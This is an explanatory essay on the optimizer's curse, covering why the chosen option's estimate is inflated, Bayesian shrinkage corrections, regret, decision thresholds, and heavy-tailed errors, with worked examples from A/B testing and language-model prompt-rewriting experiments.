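# When overestimating the chosen option's value changes what an agent does

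## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate. This happens even when the errors in each option's estimate average out to zero. If a company ranks projects by forecast profit and funds the top one, that project will tend to earn less than forecast. If a program tries thirty versions of a piece of code on a short test and keeps the top scorer, that version will tend to score lower on a fresh test.

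People in several fields noticed this separately. In finance, K. C. Brown pointed out in 1974 that the projects a firm adopts will look as if someone had forecast their revenue too optimistically, simply because the firm turns down the projects with low forecasts. J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision-maker expected and what then happened. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its present name and proposed a remedy. (The winner's curse in auctions is a close relative, but there many bidders estimate the value of one item and the highest bidder has probably overestimated it, whereas here a single agent estimates many options.)

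### Why the highest estimate is too high

An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a committee or a piece of software. Each option has a true value μ, which is what it would deliver on average if the agent chose it. Smith and Winkler think of μ as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The agent has only an estimate V = μ + error, perhaps from a $50,000 consulting study. The noise e is the standard deviation of that error. The estimate is unbiased if the error averages zero for that option, so that many repeated studies of it would average to μ.

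Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three is negative only if all three errors are negative, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. So seven times out of eight, the agent picks an option with a positive estimate and receives zero. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85. The amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value is the *inflation*, which Smith and Winkler call disappointment.

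The expected overestimate scales with the noise, so if the errors have a standard deviation of $20,000, the agent should expect to receive about $17,000 less than the winning estimate. It also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. Based on the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, it is 0.56 standard deviations for two equal options, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. Going from ten options to thirty adds only half a standard deviation because each new estimate has to exceed a maximum that is already high.

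The optimizer's curse does not require the options to be equally good or the errors to follow a bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this by comparing the option the agent chose with the one that is truly best (they may be the same). The chosen option has at least as high an estimate, since that is why the agent chose it, and its true value is no higher. So its estimate minus its true value must be at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. The errors don't affect which option is truly best, so that option's difference averages zero. The chosen option's difference therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the errors can change the agent's choice.

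Whether the errors are shared matters a lot. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by some fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is inflated by half the fixed amount on average. If the two estimates always err together, both are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the inflation averages zero. Rival plans for developing one oil field are a bit like this, because they may all rest on the same guess about how much oil it holds. A mistake in that guess could be expensive, but it isn't the optimizer's curse, since it gives no plan an edge over another.

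### The gap between the options

Three equal options are the worst case for a given amount of noise. Smith and Winkler also worked out what happens when the true values are spaced evenly, at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with noise still 1. The inflation figures they printed for this case in 2006 were wrong, because of an error in their simulation. A reader, Tim Nieman, caught it, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) has the right ones:

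| Gap Δ between neighbouring options | Expected inflation | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The old figures still circulate. Ben-Haim's notes, for example, reproduce the 2006 page, which gives the inflation at a gap of 2 as 0.05 instead of 0.21. When the gap between the options is as large as the noise, the inflation is still more than half the noise, but anyone relying on the old figures would conclude that a modest gap makes the curse negligible.

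The decline occurs because, with a wide gap, the agent chooses the same option almost regardless of the errors, and the estimate of an option it would have chosen anyway is unbiased.

### The corrected estimate

An agent choosing between options can't see the gaps in that table, but it may have some idea of the population its options come from, such as how much projects of this kind usually earn and how widely their earnings vary. The mean m and standard deviation s of the true values in that population make up the *prior*, which is what the agent believes about an option before estimating it.

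Suppose that both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular true value μ, given the estimate V, is proportional to the product of two terms, one for how common such a true value is and one for how likely it was to produce V:

exp[−(μ − m)² / 2s²] × exp[−(V − μ)² / 2e²]

The product is another bell curve in μ, so its mean sits at its peak. To find the peak, set the derivative of the exponent to zero, which gives (μ − m)/s² = (V − μ)/e². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

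m + h²(V − m), where h² = s²/(s² + e²)

The *shrinkage factor* h² is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between options rather than error. If the error is tiny compared with those differences, h² is close to 1 and the agent can use its estimates nearly unadjusted. If the error is much larger than the differences, h² is close to 0 and even a very high estimate should hardly move the agent from the population mean.

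For example, suppose projects of a certain kind earn 10 on average, with a spread of 3, and the noise in the estimates is 4. Then h² = 9/25 = 0.36. A project with an estimate of 20 has a corrected estimate of 10 + 0.36 × 10 = 13.6. A naive agent, which treats raw estimates as true values, expects 20.

Even an unbiased estimate needs correcting when an agent uses it to choose between options. Smith and Winkler explain why in a passage that a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* picked out as the crucial one. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out when the true value is fixed and the estimate is repeated. But an agent about to choose knows the estimates and not the true values, so it needs the average true value among options with estimates like these. The corrected estimate provides that average. Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate then adds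 no further bias, because the choice depends only on estimates that the correction has already taken into account.

The same quantities determine the size of the curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive a formula that reduces to (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ when the errors are independent. Here κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are projects (the 0.85, 1.54 and 2.04 from before). With ten projects from the population above, the highest estimate averages about 17.7 and the true value of that project averages about 12.8, so the average inflation is 4.9. If all ten projects had been equally good, it would have been 6.2.

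Hu and Tang also tested this by having small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model proposed four rewrites, and the loop scored them on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured held-out accuracy on 600 separate questions that played no part in the selection. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by 9.1 percentage points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 3.2 points when it had 64. The statistical model, adjusted because the loop accepts only apparent improvements, predicted 9.0 and 3.8. These predictions were close on average but could be far off on individual tasks. On one task with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and on another it was 1.9 against 5.9. By the end of the runs, after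 many rounds on the same questions, the loops' own scores were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

They also tested shrinkage on runs where they had scored every candidate on the held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the winners' measured lead over the other candidates in their round was too large by 5.0 points on average. Multiplying the measured lead by an estimated shrinkage factor brought the average to within 0.6 points of the lead on the held-out questions.

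In his notes, Ben-Haim questions where the prior comes from, and another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complains that the adjustment merely produces new estimates with the same problem. This objection seems half right, because the new estimates avoid the problem if m, s and e are correct but keep some of it if they are wrong. An agent in the project example that believed the spread was 6 when it was 3 would use h² = 0.69 and correct the estimate of 20 only to 16.9, which is still 3.3 too high. An agent that underestimated the spread would undervalue its best options.

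The normal distribution is also an assumption, and sometimes a poor one. In Hu and Tang's data, a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, and where the effects had such heavy tails, the normal formula gave the measurements too much weight. *Updating Toward the Signal* warns more generally that, without restrictions on the distributions, the corrected value need not lie between the prior mean and the estimate.

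### Inflation and regret

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the "curse" is over-optimism about value, not bad decision-making. The usual measure of how bad a choice was is *regret*, the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two. Their subject is randomized experiments in which a firm tries several versions of something and adopts the one that did best. (They say "winner's curse" for what is here the optimizer's curse.) The winner's estimate can be too high in comparison with two different things, its own true value or the true value of the best option, and Berman and colleagues subtract one excess from the other:

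(V_chosen − μ_chosen) − (V_chosen − μ_best) = μ_best − μ_chosen = regret

The first bracket is the inflation. The estimate V_chosen cancels, so regret depends only on which option the agent picked.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 6. If the agent estimates A at 15 and B at 7, it picks A. The inflation is 5 and the regret is zero. If it estimates A at 9 and B at 12, it picks B. The inflation is 12 − 6 = 6, the estimate exceeds the best option's true value by 12 − 10 = 2, and the regret is 6 − 2 = 4. Regret can also occur without inflation. If the agent estimates A at 5 and B at 6, it picks B and its estimate of B is correct, but it still has a regret of 4 because it underestimated A.

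Expected inflation equals expected regret plus the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best true value. When the estimates are unbiased, that amount is zero or more, so expected regret can't exceed expected inflation. Regret can make up anywhere from none to nearly all of the inflation. In Smith and Winkler's corrected table, three equal options produce the largest inflation, 0.85, but no regret, because there is no wrong choice. At a gap of 2 between true values, the inflation is only 0.21, but the agent picks a wrong option 8% of the time and loses at least 2 each time, so the expected regret is at least 0.16. Shrinking the estimates doesn't necessarily reduce this regret, because the agent makes the same choices if the correction leaves the options in the same order.

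## When does the overestimate leave the choice unchanged?

Suppose an agent has estimated the value of several projects and is about to fund the one with the highest estimate. It then learns about the optimizer's curse and corrects all its estimates. If the projects come from one population and the estimates are equally noisy, with normally distributed errors, the agent will still fund the same project.

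The proof is short. Each corrected estimate is m + h²(V − m), with the same m and h² for every project, so for any two projects A and B:

corrected A − corrected B = h²(V_A − V_B)

Because h² is positive, A leads after the correction exactly when it led before. In the earlier population, where projects earn 10 on average with a spread of 3 and the noise is 4, estimates of 20 and 18 become 13.6 and 12.9. The lead shrinks from 2 to 0.7, but the same project is still ahead.

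The agent doesn't need to know m, s or e for this to work. If it gets them wrong, it will misjudge what it will receive, but it will still rank the projects in the same order. A naive agent will also rank them in that order. Since all of these agents pick the same project, they have the same regret.

Correcting only the winner's estimate is a mistake. The best-looking of ten such projects has an estimate that is 4.9 too high on average, and an agent that subtracted 4.9 from the 20 would get 15.1 and switch to the runner-up at 18. But 18 is also a high estimate and is probably too high as well. Senn (2008) discusses the principle behind this, which he calls Dawid's selection paradox, after the statistician Philip Dawid. A Bayesian who already knows an option's estimate shouldn't change their belief about the option on learning that this estimate was the largest. With a known prior and independent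 errors, the other estimates carry no information about this option's true value, so beating them is no reason for a further discount.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in an online discussion that, in what he called the standard setting, the curse changes a naive agent's estimate of the action it chooses but not which action it chooses. He therefore thinks the curse is a valid criticism of people who make claims about how good their favourite option is without allowing for the curse, but not of people who make decisions by calculating expected values.

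This conclusion depends on several conditions:

- **Every estimate has the same noise.** This rules out comparing a project that someone studied for a year with one that someone sketched in an afternoon.
- **Every option has the same prior.** This rules out mixing routine projects with speculative ones.
- **The agent chooses only among the options it has estimated.** This rules out doing nothing, keeping a default or looking for another option.
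- **Nobody uses the number after the choice.** This rules out setting a budget by it, planning around it or reporting it to someone else who has to decide.
- **Very large errors are rare enough that a higher estimate is always better news.** This rules out some kinds of heavy-tailed noise, as explained below.

### Unequal evidence

A reply to Shah in the same thread pointed out that people often have more robust evidence about some options than about others. The curse then distorts the poorly supported estimates most, and a proper Bayesian correction pushes the agent towards the better-supported options. Shah agreed, but thought that people who cited the curse had rarely made this point.

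With unequal noise, each option needs its own shrinkage factor. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for comparing machine-learning methods. If a method's results vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, the average of R runs has standard deviation σ/√R, so the factor is s²/(s² + σ²/R). The average shrinks more when the results vary more or there are fewer runs.

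In the project population, an estimate of 20 with a noise of 4 has a corrected value of 13.6. A second project has an estimate of 16, but its noise is 1, so its shrinkage factor is 0.9 and its corrected value is 15.4. The agent should pick the second project, and the first would need an estimate above 25 to overtake it. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) proves that scaling up the noise moves the posterior mean towards the prior mean for a broad class of error distributions beyond the normal, including the logistic, Laplace and uniform.

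The reply's advice to favour robust evidence can fail for options whose estimates are below the population mean, because correction raises those estimates towards the mean, and raises them more when the evidence is weaker. If the two projects had estimates of 4 (noise 4) and 6 (noise 1), their corrected values would be 7.8 and 6.4. The agent should then take the project with the weaker evidence, because its bad result is more likely to be a mistake. The advice is usually right about the option with the highest estimate in a long list, since that estimate is usually above the mean.

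Different priors can reverse the ranking of two options even when their estimates are equally noisy. Suppose project A comes from the usual population and has an estimate of 20, while project B comes from a population that averages 14, with the same spread, and has an estimate of 19. A's corrected value is 13.6 and B's is 14 + 0.36 × 5 = 15.8. The agent should prefer A only if its raw estimate is more than 7.1 points above B's. It is therefore important to decide which population an option belongs to, and two people who disagree about that can make different choices from the same estimates, each correct given their own assumptions.

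### Comparisons with something outside the set

Now suppose the agent could instead put its money in a bond that pays 15 for certain. The bond's payoff has no noise, so it doesn't shrink, but the best project's estimate shrinks from 20 to 13.6. A naive agent still picks the most promising project, but it earns 1.4 less on average than the bond would have paid.

The overestimate can also affect a decision made before the choice itself. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance first puts the agent in one of several situations, and the agent then picks one of two actions. Within each situation, it is reasonable to pick the action with the higher estimated payoff. But an agent that values the whole tree by averaging those higher estimates will overestimate it. For example, if both actions are worth zero in every situation and each estimate has noise with standard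 deviation 1, the higher estimate averages 0.56. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.56 to enter a tree that is worth nothing, even though neither action is a wrong choice once it is inside.

If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, that amount cancels when the agent compares the options with each other, but not when it compares one of them with the bond. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how valuable its actions are, overestimating every action equally also leaves its choice unchanged.

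Suppose three projects from the usual population have estimates of 20, 17 and 14. With independent errors only, the corrected values are 13.6, 12.5 and 11.4. Now suppose one forecaster used the same guess about economic growth in all three estimates, which adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 5. The correction still multiplies the gaps between the projects by 0.36, but the average of the three estimates, 17, is now much less reliable. Real differences between sets of three projects contribute a variance of 9/3 = 3 to that average, the independent errors contribute 16/3 and the shared error contributes 25, so the agent should keep only 3/33.3, or 9%, of the average's distance from 10. The corrected values become 11.7, 10.6 and 9.6. The ranking and the gaps are the same as before, but if a safe investment pays 12.5, the agent should now turn down all three projects instead of choosing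 the first.

The errors cancel exactly only if the shared mistake adds the same amount to each estimate, and a shared assumption may not do that. Suppose everyone believes an oil field holds 100 million barrels, when it really holds 60 million. One plan recovers 30% of the oil and costs the equivalent of 10 million barrels, so its estimated value is 20 million barrels and its true value is 8 million. Another recovers 50% and costs 24 million, so its estimated value is 26 million and its true value is 6 million. The wrong assumption adds more to the estimate for the plan that extracts more oil, which makes the worse plan look better.

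### When a higher estimate is worse news

The proof used the formula for normal distributions, in which the corrected estimate always rises with the raw one. Under other assumptions this may not hold, and correction can then change the order of the options even if they all have the same prior and the same noise.

The standard example combines a normal prior with errors from a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has such heavy tails that its standard deviation is infinite. Let the prior have mean 0 and spread 1, and scale the errors so that half of them are smaller than 1 in size. About 6% of them are then larger than 10. Numerical integration gives these corrected estimates, next to those for normal errors with a noise of 1:

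| Raw estimate | Corrected, normal errors | Corrected, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With Cauchy errors, the agent should prefer an option with an estimate of 2 to one with an estimate of 10. The estimate could be 10 because the option is really worth 10, or because it is worth 0 and the error was 10. Under the prior, a true value of 10 is e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as a true value of 0, whereas a Cauchy error of 10 is about a hundredth as likely as an error near zero. So the estimate is almost certainly wrong, and the agent learns little from it. With normal errors, the two explanations are equally unlikely, and the agent should value the option at 5, halfway between them.

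*Bayesian surprise* (2017) works through this case and the reverse, a Cauchy prior with normal errors. In the reverse case, true values are sometimes enormous but errors never are, so the agent should believe an extreme estimate almost completely. If both distributions are Cauchy, the agent ends up with two hypotheses, that the true value is near the estimate or that it is near zero.

Statisticians have long known this as outlier rejection. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling*, trace the observation to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. In 1973, Dawid established the conditions on the prior and the errors under which the posterior disregards a single observation as it becomes more extreme. O'Hagan considered samples of several observations in 1979. This case matters when an agent has measured each option more than once, because the agent can discount one wild measurement and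 still learn from the others.

A sufficient condition for keeping the order is that the error density is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal, logistic, Laplace and uniform distributions all satisfy this, and the Cauchy doesn't. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves the result for any prior at all. Take a lower and a higher estimate, and ask how much more likely each true value makes the higher one than the lower one. With log-concave errors, this ratio never falls as the true value rises. So replacing the lower estimate with the higher one can only move belief from low true values to high ones, and every quantile of the posterior rises or stays put. The mean does too. (If it stays put, the two options are equally good bets and picking either costs nothing.)

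The second step fails when the errors follow a Cauchy distribution. If the scale is 1, an estimate of 2 is five times as likely when the true value is 2 as when it is 0. An estimate of 10 is only about 1.6 times as likely, so the higher estimate is weaker evidence that the true value is 2 rather than 0.

Heavy tails in the true values therefore don't change the order of the options by themselves, and heavy-tailed errors don't always change it either. If the prior and the errors are both Cauchy with the same scale and the prior is centred on zero, the true value and the error are interchangeable, so the corrected estimate is exactly half the raw one and the order stays the same.

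Occasional blunders are enough for this to matter, even if real estimates don't follow a Cauchy distribution. Suppose the usual project estimates have a noise of 4, but one in a hundred contains a serious mistake, such as a wrong unit in a spreadsheet, and has a noise of 40. After correction, an estimate of 20 is worth about 13.6, and one of 25 is worth 14.9. But an estimate of 30 is worth only 11.8, because there is a 77% chance that it contains a blunder, and an estimate of 40 is worth 10.2. An agent that tries thousands of options will come across many blunders and is likely to choose one if it picks the highest raw estimate, so it would do better to check that estimate first.

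### Wrong choices that correction can't prevent

When the conditions do hold, the agent can still miss the best project. Among ten projects from the usual population with ordinary normal noise, the best one is worth 14.6 on average, but the one with the highest estimate is worth 12.8. Correcting the estimates removes the average overestimate of 4.9 points but doesn't reduce the regret of 1.8 points. No other way of choosing from the same estimates would do better on average, because each corrected estimate is the project's expected true value and the agent already picks the highest.

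The agent can at least use the correction to estimate how uncertain its ranking is. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* gives a formula for the probability that one option is truly better than another. The agent divides the gap between the corrected estimates by the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty about that gap, then looks up the result in the normal distribution. For the projects estimated at 20 and 18, the corrected gap is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 3.4, which gives a 58% chance that the leader is better. The agent should still pick the leader, even though there is a 42% chance that the runner-up is better.

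Berman and colleagues reached a compatible result in simulated experiments with two treatments. They recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages to minimise regret when the treatments truly differ, and they attribute the averages' good performance to using all of the data to find the better treatment. When the treatments were equally good, the method made no difference. To estimate the winner's value when the treatments are similar, they recommend cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose the winner and to value it.

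The agent needs better information to reduce the regret. If it measured each of the ten projects four times independently instead of once, the noise would fall from 4 to 2 and the average regret would fall from 1.8 to 0.8.

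## When does an agent act although doing nothing was better?

Noise can mislead an agent even when it has only one option. Suppose the agent can act on the option or abstain, and abstaining is worth a known amount T. A naive agent acts whenever its estimate of the option's value is above T. Marks (2013) points out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that an option accepted because its estimate exceeded a threshold tends to be worth less than the estimate. A satisficer is someone who takes an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *The Satisficer's Curse* cites a 1974 remark by K. C. Brown about the projects that firms adopt, which concerns the same kind of choice.

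Take an option whose true value is exactly T. Half of its possible estimates are above the bar and half are below. The errors average zero over all of them, but the agent acts only when the error is positive, and those errors average 0.8 times the noise. In general, the average error among passing estimates is e × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), where a = (T − μ)/e, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a and Φ is the area to the left of a. The worse the option, the luckier it has to be to pass:

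| True value of the option | Chance of passing | Average overestimate if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| T − 2e | 2% | 2.37e |
| T − e | 16% | 1.53e |
| T | 50% | 0.80e |
| T + e | 84% | 0.29e |
| T + 2e | 98% | 0.06e |

Marks calls this the most general of the three curses, ahead of the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse, and that seems right. When an agent picks the highest of ten estimates, each option has to beat the best of the other nine to be chosen, so the best rival's estimate is a threshold. Marks's definition mentions a positive threshold, but the argument doesn't depend on the threshold's sign.

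### The right bar

Overestimating an accepted option is only harmful if the agent should have turned it down. It should act when the corrected estimate is above T:

m + h²(V − m) > T

Subtracting m, dividing by h² and adding m back gives V > m + (T − m)/h². Since 1/h² = 1 + e²/s², this is the same as

V > T + (T − m) × e²/s²

The agent should therefore act only when an option's raw estimate exceeds T plus an adjustment. The adjustment depends on how much better doing nothing is than a typical option, and on how large the noise in the estimates is compared with the real differences between options.

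If the average option is worth as much as abstaining, the adjustment is zero and the naive agent makes the best choices its estimates allow. Suppose m and T are both 0, and s and e are both 1. The agent accepts half of the options it sees. Their estimates average 1.13 and their true values average 0.56, so it overestimates them by a factor of two, but no other rule based on the same estimates would do better.

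When the value of abstaining is raised to 1, the naive agent acts on 24% of options. These have an average estimate of 1.83 but an average true value of 0.92, so acting on them loses an average of 0.08 compared with abstaining. Averaged over all options, including those it declines, the agent does 0.020 worse per option than if it had ignored its estimates and always abstained.

In this example, the agent should act only when its estimate is above 2. An agent that follows this rule acts only 7.9% of the time, on options worth 1.32 on average, and gains 0.025 per option considered. The two agents differ on options with estimates between 1 and 2, which make up 16% of the total and are worth only 0.72 on average.

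The agent with the right bar overestimates the options it accepts by more than the naive agent does (1.32 on average, against 0.92), because only very high estimates clear its bar. So the size of the overestimate is a poor guide to whether an agent acts too often.

When typical options are better than abstaining, the naive bar is too high. If the average option is worth 2 and everything else stays the same, the right bar is 0. The naive agent still requires an estimate above 1, so it turns down 24% of options, which are worth 1.08 on average. It gains 0.980 per option over abstaining, whereas acting on everything without any estimates would gain 1 and using the right bar would gain 1.025. An agent that raised the bar as a precaution against the curse would turn down even more good options.

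An agent that ranks similar options doesn't need to know m and s, but an agent that decides whether to act does. In the example where the right bar is 2, an agent that believed the spread was 2 when it was really 1 would set its bar at 1.25 and gain almost nothing over abstaining. If it believed the spread was 0.5, it would set its bar at 5 and hardly ever act. When typical options are worse than abstaining, setting the bar too high can only forfeit gains, but setting it too low can leave the agent worse off than doing nothing.

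### More options, more passes

The more options an agent looks at, the more likely it is that at least one passes the bar. The table below uses the population in which the average option is worth 0 and abstaining is worth 1. The agent acts on the option with the highest estimate if it passes the bar.

| Number of options | Chance that one passes the naive bar of 1 | Chance that one passes a bar of 2 | Gain over abstaining, naive bar | Gain over abstaining, bar of 2 |
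|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 8% | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 75% | 34% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 94% | 56% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 30 | over 99% | 91% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

With five options, the naive agent acts three times out of four and gains almost nothing by it. With thirty, it nearly always acts, but this does little harm, because the highest of thirty estimates is usually above 2 anyway and the option with that estimate is usually worth taking.

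This depends on the options really being different from each other. Suppose they are all worth 0, with noise of 1 and abstaining still worth 1. Each option passes the naive bar 16% of the time, at least one of ten passes 82% of the time, and at least one of thirty passes 99% of the time. Every act then loses 1. The formula gives the right answer here too: as the spread s shrinks towards zero, the right bar rises without limit, and the agent should never act. (Hu and Tang derive a version of this result for AI systems that keep apparent improvements to themselves.)

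### Bars for online experiments

Internet companies face this decision thousands of times a year. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to see either the current version of its website or a changed version, then decides whether to adopt the change. The estimate is the measured improvement. Abstaining means keeping the current version, so T is zero if adopting the change is free.

The usual rule is to adopt a change when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the change made no difference. In a test only for improvements, the measured improvement must therefore exceed 1.645 times its standard error, whatever the company knows about how good its changes usually are.

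*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives the right bar for T = 0, −m × e²/s², and notes that there is no reason for the usual rule to match it. In the paper's example, a firm with 1,000 business units, such as shops, considers an innovation from a population of innovations that reduce revenue by 5% on average, with a spread of 5%. If the firm tries it in 110 units, the noise is 2.9% and the right bar is a measured gain of 1.6%, or 0.57 times the noise. The usual rule would require 4.7%, so it can be too strict even when the typical idea is quite harmful.

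Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, estimated the prior from experiments that eBay ran in 2016. The average effect of a change on revenue was −0.02%, and the typical noise was 0.30%. In a typical experiment, it was best to adopt a change if its measured gain was at least 0.04%, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.45. The usual significance test would require 0.49%. eBay should therefore have adopted nearly any change with a measured gain, which is almost exactly what a naive agent would do.

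Goldberg and Johndrow offer a partial defence of the stricter rule. When a change failed its test, the team would often modify it and test it again, and a change that gets many attempts will eventually pass by luck. About 99% of eBay's features had nine tests or fewer in the year, and dividing 0.45 by nine gives 0.05. But they find this unsatisfactory, and if the modifications don't really alter the feature's value, it is better to pool all the results than to judge each one separately. In the earlier example with a noise of 1, an option worth 0 has a 79% chance of passing the naive bar of 1 at least once in nine attempts. The average of the nine results has a noise of only a third, so it has about a 0.1% chance of passing.

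In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) studied 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimated that 18% to 25% of the results that were significant at the 5% level, in either direction, came from changes with no effect. They attributed this mostly to the large share of changes that have no effect, about 70%, rather than to weak tests. They recommend that experimenters expect one in five significant changes to be ineffective once deployed, and consider testing several variations in two stages.

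The rate of false discoveries alone doesn't show that companies should require stronger evidence before adopting a change, because it doesn't measure how much harm each false discovery does. Adopting a change that does nothing is harmless if adoption is free. The blog post *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) takes roughly this view, arguing that improving a website isn't like a drug trial and that even companies that do their statistics badly are probably benefiting from their tests.

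On the other side, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimated that a firm loses 1.95% in lift, meaning improvement in the measured outcome, when it makes a false discovery. That loss is larger than about three quarters of the lifts observed in the study. The estimate assumes that a false discovery makes the experimenter stop looking for a better version. The disagreement is largely about T. If adopting an ineffective version ends the search, abstaining is worth more than the current version alone because it includes the chance of finding something better, so the bar for adopting a new version should be higher than zero.

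### When a few options are worth far more than the rest

In records of online experiments, true values don't follow the normal distribution that the formula for the right bar assumes. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, with an average of about 19 million users each. They estimated that the average change made searches slightly less successful. They also found that the distribution had extremely heavy tails. For large x, the probability of an effect larger than x falls roughly as x^−1.15, so effects above a threshold ten times as high are only about 14 times as rare. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of this work as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

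How this changes the bar depends on the cost of acting. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) calculates the best bar for a typical Bing experiment, with a noise of 0.0224%, under a heavy-tailed prior close to the one estimated in the paper. It compares this prior with two normal priors, one with the same centre and scale and a wider one that matches the variance in the Bing data. The heavy-tailed column below contains the paper's results, and the other two come from applying the formula to its normal priors. Bars are in multiples of the noise, and costs are in percentage points of search quality.

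| Cost of adopting a change | Heavy-tailed prior | Normal prior, matched variance | Normal prior, same centre and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.39 | 1.2 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 3.61 | 5.7 | 129 |

Under a heavy-tailed prior, an agent needs a smaller estimate to act than under the narrow normal prior, whatever the cost of acting. Under the narrow prior, large effects almost never happen, so a large estimate must be an error. Compared with the wider normal prior, the heavy-tailed prior requires a larger estimate when the cost of acting is low and a smaller one when it is high. Under the heavy-tailed prior, most changes do very little, so a small positive result is probably luck and should be shrunk a lot. A very large result is more likely to be real, because large effects are more common than errors of that size.

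The table also shows how quickly this happens. An estimate exactly at the bar has a corrected value equal to the cost of adopting, so the corrected value is 0.01 for an estimate of 0.054 (2.39 times the noise) and 0.05 for an estimate of 0.081. The corrected value rises by 0.04 while the estimate rises by only 0.027. With a normal prior, the corrected value can never rise faster than the estimate.

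The newsletter concludes that marketers should treat barely significant results as not significant at all. This is good advice about how much to expect from such a change, and about whether to adopt it if adoption has a real cost. But if adoption is free, the best threshold in the table is 0.47 times the noise, a p-value of 32%, so the company should adopt many changes that are probably worth very little.

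Goldberg and Johndrow found a related effect when they kept eBay's heavy-tailed prior but varied the average quality of changes. As the average gets worse, the bar first rises, though more slowly than the normal formula implies. Once the average is further below zero than the size of the noise, the bar starts to fall. If changes usually lose a lot and one shows a small gain, an error large enough to explain that gain would be very unusual, so it is more plausible that the change is a real exception.

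This all assumes the outliers are real. Azevedo and colleagues warn in their 2018 paper that broken experiments can produce a few enormous results even if the true effects are normally distributed, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the true effects have heavy tails. They removed experiments that showed signs of such problems. Whether the outliers are real seems like the most important thing for an agent to check when setting a bar, because heavy-tailed errors, unlike heavy-tailed true effects, are a reason to distrust the largest estimates.

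### Acts that can't be undone

The right bar so far is based on weighing the two kinds of mistake equally. Acting on an option worth 0.5 less than abstaining is exactly as bad as turning down one worth 0.5 more. This equal weighting may be wrong if an act can do permanent damage.

In the earlier example, the average option is worth 0, abstaining is worth 1, the spread and the noise are both 1, and the right bar is 2. If each unit lost by acting matters three times as much as a unit gained, the bar rises to about 2.6. The corrected estimate alone is then no longer enough to decide, because the agent also has to consider how far below 1 the true value might be. After one measurement, the true value still has a standard deviation of 0.71 around the corrected estimate.

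Being able to undo an act changes the bar much more. Suppose the agent discovers the option's true value a tenth of the way through the project and can then return to abstaining with no further loss, but learns nothing if it never starts. A bad option then loses only a tenth as much as before, while a good one still delivers its full value. The best bar falls to about 0.73, below the naive bar of 1, so a naive agent is too cautious even though it still overestimates the options it tries.

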